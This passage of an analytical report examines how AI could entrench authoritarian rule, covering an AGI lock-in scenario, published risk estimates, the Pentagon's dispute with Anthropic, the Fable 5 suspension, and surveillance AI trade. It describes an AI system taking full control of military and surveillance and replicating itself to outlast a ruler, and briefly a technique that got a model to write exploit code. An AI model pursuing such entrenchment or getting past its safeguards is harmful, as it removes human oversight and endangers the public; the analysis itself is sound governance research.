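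AI might have somewhat reduced resistance from within. In 1978 the leadership purged its own officials and soldiers near the Vietnamese border. Some of those who escaped to Vietnam returned with the invading army and formed the next government. Accurate information about who was loyal might have prevented some of these defections. But the regime tortured prisoners until they confessed, and leaders who wanted confessions might have ignored an AI system that found no plot.

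Succession never became a problem for the Khmer Rouge, since Pol Pot lived until 1998. The regime fell because it attacked Vietnam, which had a larger and more experienced army. AI weapons could have saved it only if they had been much better than Vietnam's, and the regime could not have built them after killing so many educated Cambodians. It would have depended on China, its main ally, for them. An AI adviser might have warned against the border raids that provoked Vietnam, but the leaders would have had to listen.

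The Khmer Rouge was extremely effective at repression but fell within four years. Such a short-lived government can also kill more of its people than one that lasts for generations, so how long AI helps a regime last is a poor measure of the harm AI could do.

### Storing a ruler's goals in AI

The argument that a dictatorship could become permanent does not depend on better police work. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, could preserve a set of goals and keep carrying them out for an extremely long time. This is *lock-in*. 80,000 Hours calls their report the most extensive discussion it has seen of whether a ruler could do this, and describes how it might work:

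1. A ruler directs an advanced AI system to pursue certain goals, such as keeping a particular ideology in power.
2. The system gets full control of the armed forces, surveillance and computer security.
3. It keeps many copies of itself, uses error correction to repair any that change, and moves to new machines as the old ones wear out.
4. The ruler dies, and the system continues.

Error correction is the most secure part of the argument, because computers already depend on it. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance a year of losing a particular piece of data. With three copies and a yearly check that restores the version most copies share, the data is lost only if at least two copies fail in the same year, a chance of about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance is about 0.001%. More copies can make it as small as the ruler likes, but only if the copies fail independently, so a hacker who changed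 them all at once would defeat the check.

People have preserved laws and scriptures word for word for centuries, but later generations interpret them differently or stop enforcing them. AI lock-in would preserve the interpreter along with the text, so an exact copy of the AI, given the same case 500 years later, would reach the same decision. This would prevent the kind of change that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao.

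The argument needs several assumptions:

- AI can run a state's defence and policing without people who might refuse.
- Developers can give it the goals the ruler intends. Error correction would preserve a mistake just as faithfully.
- Those goals still give workable instructions in situations the ruler never imagined.
- Robots or obedient workers keep supplying electricity, chips and repairs.
- No foreign state, rebel group or rival AI becomes strong enough to destroy the system.
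- The ruler hands over control, and no one changes the goals afterwards.

Under the last assumption, the ruler faces a difficult choice. If the ruler keeps the power to change the AI's goals, an heir or a plotter could steal it, but if the ruler gives it up, no one, including the ruler, can fix a mistake. Many dictators refuse even to name a successor, so they may be slow to create an AI successor they can't remove.

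The assumption about rivals is also very demanding. Preserving a regime's goals does not protect it from invasion, so a locked-in regime could still lose a war to an equally advanced state. It would need to dominate such states, deter them indefinitely or reach a settlement with them that held for as long as the regime lasted.

Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* had earlier acknowledged that lock-in was one of the least developed parts of its author's case for the importance of this century, and that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* provides much of the missing analysis of whether lock-in is possible, but how likely it is depends on politics as well as technology.

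### Published estimates

Two published estimates put numbers on stable totalitarianism. Both are personal judgements, which no one can check against a record of past cases.

80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century and gets about 0.3%, or one chance in 330.

| Step | Estimate | Overall result if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Technology makes entrenchment possible | 25% | 1.25% |
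| A leader or group tries to use it | 25% | 1.25% |
| They gain a decisive advantage over rivals and succeed | 5% | 6.25% |

The last step lowers the estimate most. A reader who was convinced by *AGI and Lock-in* and expected AGI within the century might treat the first step as almost certain, but the total would still be only a little over 1%. The 25% chance that anyone tries also looks low, given how many rulers have tried to hold power for life. Even if both steps were certain, though, the total would be no higher than 5%.

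80,000 Hours chose 5% for the last step partly because it expects other countries to resist. Althaus, a researcher who has written about the risks from malevolent leaders, questions how far to rely on that expectation, and thinks the danger is considerably higher than the article first suggested. The article originally put the figure at about 1 in 30,000. After feedback, 80,000 Hours raised it about 90-fold, which suggests how uncertain these guesses are.

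In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. The estimate depends most on the number of independent countries. Caplan lowers it to 0.1% if that number does not fall and raises it to 25% if only one country remains. If those were the only two possibilities, the overall 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state. Caplan reasons that a world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no freer countries to tempt its future leaders.

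Technology makes less difference in Caplan's estimates, which use genetic screening for personality as the example. Caplan estimates that cheap, accurate screening would raise the probability to 10% if governments regulated it extensively, and lower it to 3% if people stayed free to make their own reproductive choices. Caplan worries more broadly about any technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and an AI that carried out a dead ruler's wishes would do that more directly than screening.

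Caplan's 5%, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5% a century, which is close to the figure from 80,000 Hours. The agreement means little because the two estimates describe different events and neither is based on much data.

Both estimates also leave out a less extreme outcome, a totalitarian government that lasts in only one country. Caplan's estimate concerns a world government, and the 80,000 Hours calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals. But 80,000 Hours also describes a totalitarian government that entrenches itself in one large country with technology it has bought, copied or stolen, and suggests that control of a single powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the distant future. Such a government could last longer than a human lifetime without being permanent. If its chance of falling each year were 0.5%, a tenth of the historical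 rate, it would have about a 61% chance of lasting a century.

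## How governments gain control of AI companies at home

Companies own the most capable AI models, so a government that wants to use these models against its own people may first need control of the companies. It can gain that control with tools that democracies already have, such as contracts, export rules and emergency laws. A government with good intentions may also build that control and then lose power to one with worse intentions. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, so the records of those two governments matter most.

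### Six instruments

| Instrument | What it lets a government do | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Set terms for the AI it buys, and exclude suppliers that refuse them | The supplier, by refusing, or a court |
| Early access | Test and use a model before the public can | The developer, if access is really voluntary |
| Licensing | Block a release until officials approve it | The legislature, which normally has to authorise the system, or a court |
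| Export controls | Keep a model from foreigners, including those living in the country | The legislature or a court |
| Emergency powers | Order a company to supply what the government needs | The legislature or a court |
| Nationalisation | Take over the weights, the compute and the company | The legislature, a court, or staff who refuse to stay |

The weaker instruments work better when a government can threaten the stronger ones. A company may agree to voluntary testing because it fears an export ban, or accept a contract because it fears an emergency order.

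The main American emergency law for this purpose is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. Whether it could force a company to retrain a model or drop its conditions of use is untested.

Nationalisation would probably need a new law. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do so, and the owners got their mills back. A court might have more trouble undoing the seizure of an AI company. It could return the offices and data centres, but officials who had copied the model weights might keep using them.

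### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government used its purchasing power heavily in early 2026. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has since renamed the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce them.

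In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous lethal weapons and on surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If the second argument is right, a promise to obey the law gives little protection, because the law may allow the government to do things that were once impractical.

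The surveillance limit protected only Americans, so this part of Anthropic's refusal would not have helped people in other countries, who also cannot vote in American elections. The same terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive hacking and do some kinds of intelligence collection.

The dispute came to a head within ten days:

- **24 February:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
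- **26 February:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.
- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal designation.

OpenAI signed its own contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". A company can refuse to supply its own model, but it can't keep AI from a government that can buy from other companies.

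#### The government's reasons

The government's main argument was that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. This is a serious argument in a democracy, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive.

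Officials also said that they could not rely on Claude. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation. In court in May, the government's lawyer said that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might add new limits later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

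Governments have reason to worry that a company could build hidden loyalties into the models it supplies. But the evidence for this fear was weak in Anthropic's case. Anthropic gave uncontradicted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the model was running on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also tested each new model before using it. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

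#### Two rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against it by two votes to one.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law that Congress wrote in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
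| Whose actions can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether the government treated Anthropic fairly | No, it gave the company no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it gave prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation and the wider ban | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and defence contracts |

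Lin found that the government's actions did not fit its stated fears. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security just before he declared it a threat. Michael signed a memo describing the company as hostile on 2 March, then emailed Amodei about a new contract two days later and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos.

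The appeals court read its law more broadly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the 2018 act covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority did not require a bad motive, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The court pointed to tasks Claude had already refused for government users. The best-documented refusals in the California case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

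Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security. She believed Congress meant the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

The rulings conflict more in their reasoning than in their practical effect. A disagreement over contract terms might explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it can't explain why Hegseth barred a company that makes fighter jet parts from using Claude in its unrelated civilian business. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, and her finding of retaliation is most convincing on the wider ban, which the appeals court did not restore.

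The Washington ruling weakens one possible safeguard against AI-enabled coups, which is to train models to refuse illegitimate orders. Under the majority's reading, the government may treat that training as a reason to exclude a model from its systems. Any company that wants to sell to the military therefore has a financial reason to skip that training.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

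### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. The government began planning how to handle such models.

Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on 2 June, directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order calls this arrangement voluntary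 and states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners. On 12 June the company received a letter from the government that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

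The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government could not withdraw.

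On 26 June officials let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised the government:

- expanded early access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards
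- technical staff to work with government testers
- a significant amount of compute for government testing and research
- its reports on threats before publication

The government had used a ban on foreign users to shut down a product for Americans too, and by the end of the dispute the company had promised the government more access than before. This doesn't prove that officials imposed the ban to get those promises. Anthropic described some of them as a continuation of earlier work, and it had other reasons to end the dispute. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be harder if investors thought the government might switch off its models at any time.

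#### The legal basis

Export controls usually apply to things that cross a border, such as a chip or a file. They also cover *deemed exports*, in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a chatbot fits either description, because the user receives answers but not the model's weights or source code. Regulators have treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

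The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay calls this argument weak because the rules do not treat releasing finished software to a foreigner as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

A company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic received the order as an unpublished letter, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the *Federal Register*, where the government publishes its rules.

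### Voluntary testing or a licence

On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The government cleared a broad release on 8 July. Officials finished the framework for voluntary testing in early August but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article (Conner, 2026), reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October and calls the result a de facto licensing system.

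Conner makes the fullest case for that description in the article for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Conner argues that the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that companies have seen what may happen if they disagree. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used similar language in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

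Many critics accept that governments should sometimes be able to stop a release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports such a power if a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) also considers security reviews reasonable in principle but objects to the secrecy. The government could publish the thresholds for its AI controls, so that companies know when the rules apply to them, and keep its methods of assessment classified. It has long done this for encryption and computer hardware.

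Secrecy would make the system easier to abuse. Conner imagines a government that gives the president's party early access to a new model before an election but denies it to the opposition. Under the present arrangement, the public might never find out.

There is no evidence that the government has done this. It is also unclear whether the June order was another attempt to punish Anthropic, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests. Officials also delayed a model from OpenAI, which had given the Pentagon the contract it wanted, so their worry about hacking seems to have been genuine. But they sent OpenAI a polite request and Anthropic a legal order that took effect immediately. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the difference came from the models or from the companies' relations with the White House.

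### China

China's government has more ways to control its AI companies, and fewer people can stop it from using them. Since March 2022 it has required major platforms to register any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, companies must file key details and an assessment of their own system, then update the filing when the system changes. In August 2022 the regulator published the first batch of filings, including those from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Later rules for AI-generated media and chatbots added identity checks for users and human review of politically sensitive functions. Major updates can also lead to a security review, so officials can influence how a system works as well as punish a company for what it produces.

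The Communist Party also has influence inside companies. Chinese law requires them to support the activities of party branches among their staff. In some cases the state has bought a very small stake with special rights, often called a *golden share*. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors, whereas a 1% stake would normally give an investor almost no say in how a company is run.

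Executives know that openly criticizing the government can hurt their companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, attacked China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later, the authorities stopped his financial company, Ant Group, from holding what would have been the largest initial public offering ever. The regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending, as American officials did about Fable 5. But Anthropic could sue its government for retaliation and win in one court, whereas Ant had no realistic chance of doing so.

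On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Draft controls on AI exports, published in October, would add to the government's powers. A law could give companies clearer rules, but it is unlikely to limit the Communist Party, which controls the legislature that would pass it and the courts that would interpret it.

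The party has the least control over open-weight models, because it can punish the developer but can't recall the copies on computers abroad. The US government could shut down Fable 5 worldwide because Anthropic had kept the weights.

### The inheritance problem

The inheritance problem is that a government's power over AI companies passes to the next person who holds the office, and that person may want it for something else. This can happen even if the government that created the power had good reasons and used it responsibly.

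The risk grows with the number of governments that inherit the power. Suppose each new government has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse it. The chance that at least one of the next five would be willing is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. For the next ten, it is about 65%. These figures assume that governments are independent of one another, but the same party may win several elections in a row. Still, one abusive government may be enough to bring about authoritarian rule if it uses the power to avoid losing the next election.

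In the Anthropic dispute, officials used powers inherited from laws written for other threats. Congress passed the older law because it feared that global supply chains would leave military systems open to attack. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In 2026, Hegseth used that law against Anthropic, an American company that had received a top-secret security clearance. The export-control letter cited a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to almost all foreigners.

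New governments can also give up powers they inherit. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, recalls that Trump, within hours of returning to office in January 2025, cancelled President Biden's order requiring frontier developers to share their safety test results with the government. That May, his administration also scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled exports. When officials wanted to restrict Fable 5 a year later, they had to rely on a more doubtful legal argument, partly because the export category for model weights no longer existed. Repealing a power can therefore make it harder to use later, but in this case the administration found another power to use instead.

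### Whether the checks held

Poland shows how a power can pass back and forth between rival governments while a democracy declines. The V-Dem Institute's 2021 report found that democracy had declined more in Poland over the previous decade than in any other country. In 2006, during its first period in government, the Law and Justice party set up an anti-corruption agency with wide surveillance powers. Its rivals kept the agency when they governed from 2007 to 2015. After Law and Justice returned to office, the agency bought Pegasus, Israeli spyware that can read almost everything on a phone. In 2019 it used Pegasus against Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition party's election campaign.

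Polish courts did little to prevent this surveillance. Judges approved most of it, often without knowing what the Pegasus spyware could do. Elections worked better, though slowly. The opposition lost in 2019 but won in 2023, and the new government opened investigations. In 2024 the prosecutor general reported that Polish agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people. With language models, such agencies could read the messages of far more people, which might make it harder for the opposition to win the next election.

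The United States is a less complete test because its courts, companies and elections still limit the government to varying degrees, although V-Dem no longer rates it a liberal democracy.

**Courts.** Judge Lin blocked the broad measures against Anthropic within weeks, in March, and struck them down in August. But courts are more cautious about military decisions. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation after weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. The Fable order ended after 19 days, before any court had ruled on its legality. Judges are better able to protect a company from lasting punishment than to stop a short shutdown, but even a short shutdown may change how the company behaves.

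Anthropic kept its two limits even though it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges filed briefs in its support, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But OpenAI took the Pentagon contract, so Anthropic's refusal did more to protect its own principles than to limit what the government could do with AI. Both companies later did as the government asked over the release of their models.

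American elections were still sound in 2025 by V-Dem's measures. Unless Congress acts first, the next president, who takes office in January 2029, will inherit an appeals court ruling that safety training can make a supplier a security risk, a secret system for reviewing new models, and the example of two models being switched off by letter.

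## How AI reaches authoritarian governments across borders

Most governments have no frontier AI company to take over, so they have to get AI from abroad, either directly or through companies in their own countries. They can do this in five main ways.

| Route | What the taker gets | What it still lacks | Age of the capability on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful sale | A working system, often with installation and training | The source code and the skills to replace the seller | The seller's current product, plus the time it takes to sign a contract and install it |
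| Open-weight release | A model to run, modify and keep | Chips, engineers and the developer's training data | About four to eight months behind the best published models |
| Paid or resold access | Answers from a current model, or time on current chips | Control, privacy and any guarantee of future access | New |
| Smuggled chips | Hardware for training and running models | A model, a reliable supply and the maker's support | From about a year to several years |
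| Copying or theft of a model | Some of a closed model's abilities, or all of them if a thief takes the weights | Chips, and the developer's next model | Unknown for copies, new for freshly stolen weights |

The routes can also combine. A Chinese developer might rent chips in Malaysia, use them to train a model partly on answers copied from an American model, and then publish the weights for any government to download.

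### Lawful sale

Ordinary trade is the best-documented route. *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (Global Voices, 2026) describes Iran's purchases from several sellers. The free-expression group Article 19 found that Chinese companies, including Huawei and Hikvision, had supplied Iran with facial recognition, internet filters and surveillance tools. An investigation by Le Monde and Forbidden Stories showed that Iran had also acquired FindFace, a Russian facial-recognition system. Some of the systems sold cover a whole country's internet, such as the national firewall that a Chinese company sold to Myanmar.

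A government can buy a surveillance system for its police even if nobody in the country could have built it. But the government usually needs the seller for repairs and updates, and without them the software becomes outdated. Even Russia, which sells surveillance software itself, relied on China for up to 80% of the cameras it used in 2024.

Language models are now for sale too. In June 2026 a deputy chairman of Russia's Sberbank told Reuters that the bank was offering poorer countries Russian models that would take "local values" into account. Global Voices doubts that Russia will supply language models to autocracies worldwide, because the lawmakers who write its AI rules know little about the technology. The IT expert Alexander Isavnin separately said that Russian models lag behind American and Chinese ones.

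### Who buys surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues, the economists who studied facial recognition in Chinese prefectures, also measured international trade in the technology in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (updated April 2025). They started with 1,300 sources from a Carnegie Endowment report and confirmed that 313 of them described real deals. They then searched for other deals by the same companies and by the 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. Software identified the seller, buyer and year of each deal, and research assistants checked the results.

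The study found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing countries. China had the most export deals (250), followed by the United States (215). The main analysis covers only the 100 largest economies, which leaves 1,488 deals. Within that group, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

China is a large exporter of many goods, so the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robotics and genomics products. After they adjusted for distance and the size of each economy, China was no more likely than other exporters to sell those other goods to a given country. Its advantage in surveillance AI was 47 percentage points larger than its advantage in the other goods.

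Beraja and colleagues used a standard democracy score to divide the importing countries into mature democracies and a combined group of autocracies and weak democracies.

| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI in total as autocracies and weak democracies did, partly because they are richer. The study's claim that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it is true only relative to other technology. After the same adjustments, autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to buy other advanced goods from a given country, but only about half a point less likely to buy surveillance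 AI.

Compared with its sales of other advanced goods, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such tendency. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, so aid does not explain the difference.

Autocracies and weak democracies were seven to ten percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest rose by one standard deviation. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest or in the two years after it. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but Chinese investment in infrastructure did not. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest.

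The estimates for unrest are close to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so they are less certain than the findings about China's share of the trade. Beraja and colleagues found no clear increase in purchases from the United States, and they conclude from this that governments facing unrest want Chinese AI in particular. But the American estimate is also positive, and it is so imprecise that purchases from the United States may have increased as much as those from China.

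Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections fall further between the mid-2000s and about 2020. The researchers do not claim that the technology caused this. They suggest that rulers who wanted more control both bought AI and weakened elections. When they counted only "smart city" deals, in which governments are the explicit buyers, the estimate fell by more than half and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Purchases from the United States were associated with a similar decline, though this estimate was also less certain. The buyer's intentions may matter more than which country it buys from.

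The study also includes a rare comparison of whether regimes that buy AI last longer. Of the 21 countries that imported more than the median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy. Of the 23 that imported less, five did. The difference is large, but if AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide in the same direction about 11% of the time. The heavy importers may also have had more determined rulers, who would have kept power without the technology.

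#### Limits of the trade data

The database records contracts that companies announced, but not how many cameras they installed, whether the cameras worked or whom the police watched with them. It also includes sales to private buyers. Beraja and colleagues know the value of only about 5% of the deals, so a small contract may count as much as a national one. The data end in 2021, before language models could read a population's messages cheaply.

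The study's main results cover only the 100 largest economies, so they almost certainly leave out Laos, Brunei and Timor-Leste, and probably Cambodia, but they probably include Myanmar. The World Bank's *Gross domestic product 2021* (2022) ranks Laos 118th and Brunei 133rd. MDWiki's *List of Southeast Asian countries by GDP*, which uses the bank's figures for 2022, ranks Myanmar 87th, Cambodia 105th and Timor-Leste 178th. Three of the four countries likely to be missing are non-democracies. One of them, Laos, bought a safe city system from Huawei in 2015, a deal the study itself uses as an example.

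### Open-weight models and China's draft export controls

Open-weight models let a government get AI without going through a seller, but the government still needs chips and engineers. It also can't build the next version of a model, because developers usually keep their training data and training code private even when they publish the weights, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out.

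China supplies most of the leading open-weight models, and its government may soon have more say over which ones leave the country. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban 14 of the 40 from export and require licences for the other 26. According to ChinaTalk, developers would need a licence to export the weights and core private technology of a model that meets any of these conditions:

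- Its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it. No released Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which would apply only if the developer had also trained the model on "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or social stability if leaked. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), China would ban exporting a model as a service if it was trained on the country's most sensitive "core data".

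The draft would still allow open-weight releases. It exempts technology that is already public, so anyone can keep using Kimi K3, and it promises simpler procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. But installing a covered model on foreign machines would count as an export, so a foreign government that wanted its own copy of a closed Chinese model would need Beijing's approval as well as the company's.

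China's commerce ministry justifies the controls by saying that criminals or hostile groups could use AI to attack infrastructure and government systems. The controls could also give China leverage. ChinaTalk says the list of controlled technologies has in recent years become a collection of "weaponizable dependencies", such as rare earth processing. If Beijing stopped approving new releases, governments that relied on them would be left with their existing models. Unless someone else published a better model, a government whose model is four months behind the frontier today would be 16 months behind a year later.

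Companies have had to register exports of all 40 technologies since the announcement, but the controls are not final. The law firm Akin wrote on 20 November that it was still unclear exactly which technologies and activities the controls would cover.

### Paid and resold access

Paying for access is the fastest way to get a frontier model, since a customer can use it on the day of its release. American developers restrict access from China, but resellers help customers get around the restrictions. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese companies were using networks of unauthorised resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

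A security agency takes a risk when it uses a foreign company's AI, because the company may read the questions and files the agency sends and publish what it finds, as OpenAI did with the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Buying access through a reseller may hide the agency's identity, but the reseller could also leak the material.

Customers can also rent computing power to train and run their own models. Chinese companies have done this on a large scale in Southeast Asia, because US law restricted exporting the best chips to China but not using the same chips over the internet. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. At a Senate hearing in December, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also mentioned Singapore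 and Thailand as places where Chinese developers use American chips remotely (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 19 November 2026. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from certain countries. A data centre that starts renting out chips in this way after they arrive also needs a licence. Existing providers have 90 days to get one.

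The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and the restricted group comprises China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, plus Macau, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule may slow the training of frontier models, but it still allows enough computing power for large-scale surveillance. If each chip read 2,000 tokens a second with a small model, 750 chips could process about 130 billion tokens a day, more than the 80 billion that 100 million people might write, according to the earlier estimate. The rule also does not cover at least 70 of the 92 autocracies that V-Dem counts.

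### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips give a developer hardware that no foreign cloud provider can shut off. They don't come with a model, and the buyer can't count on repairs or further shipments. But a developer that already has engineers and open-weight models may need little besides the chips.

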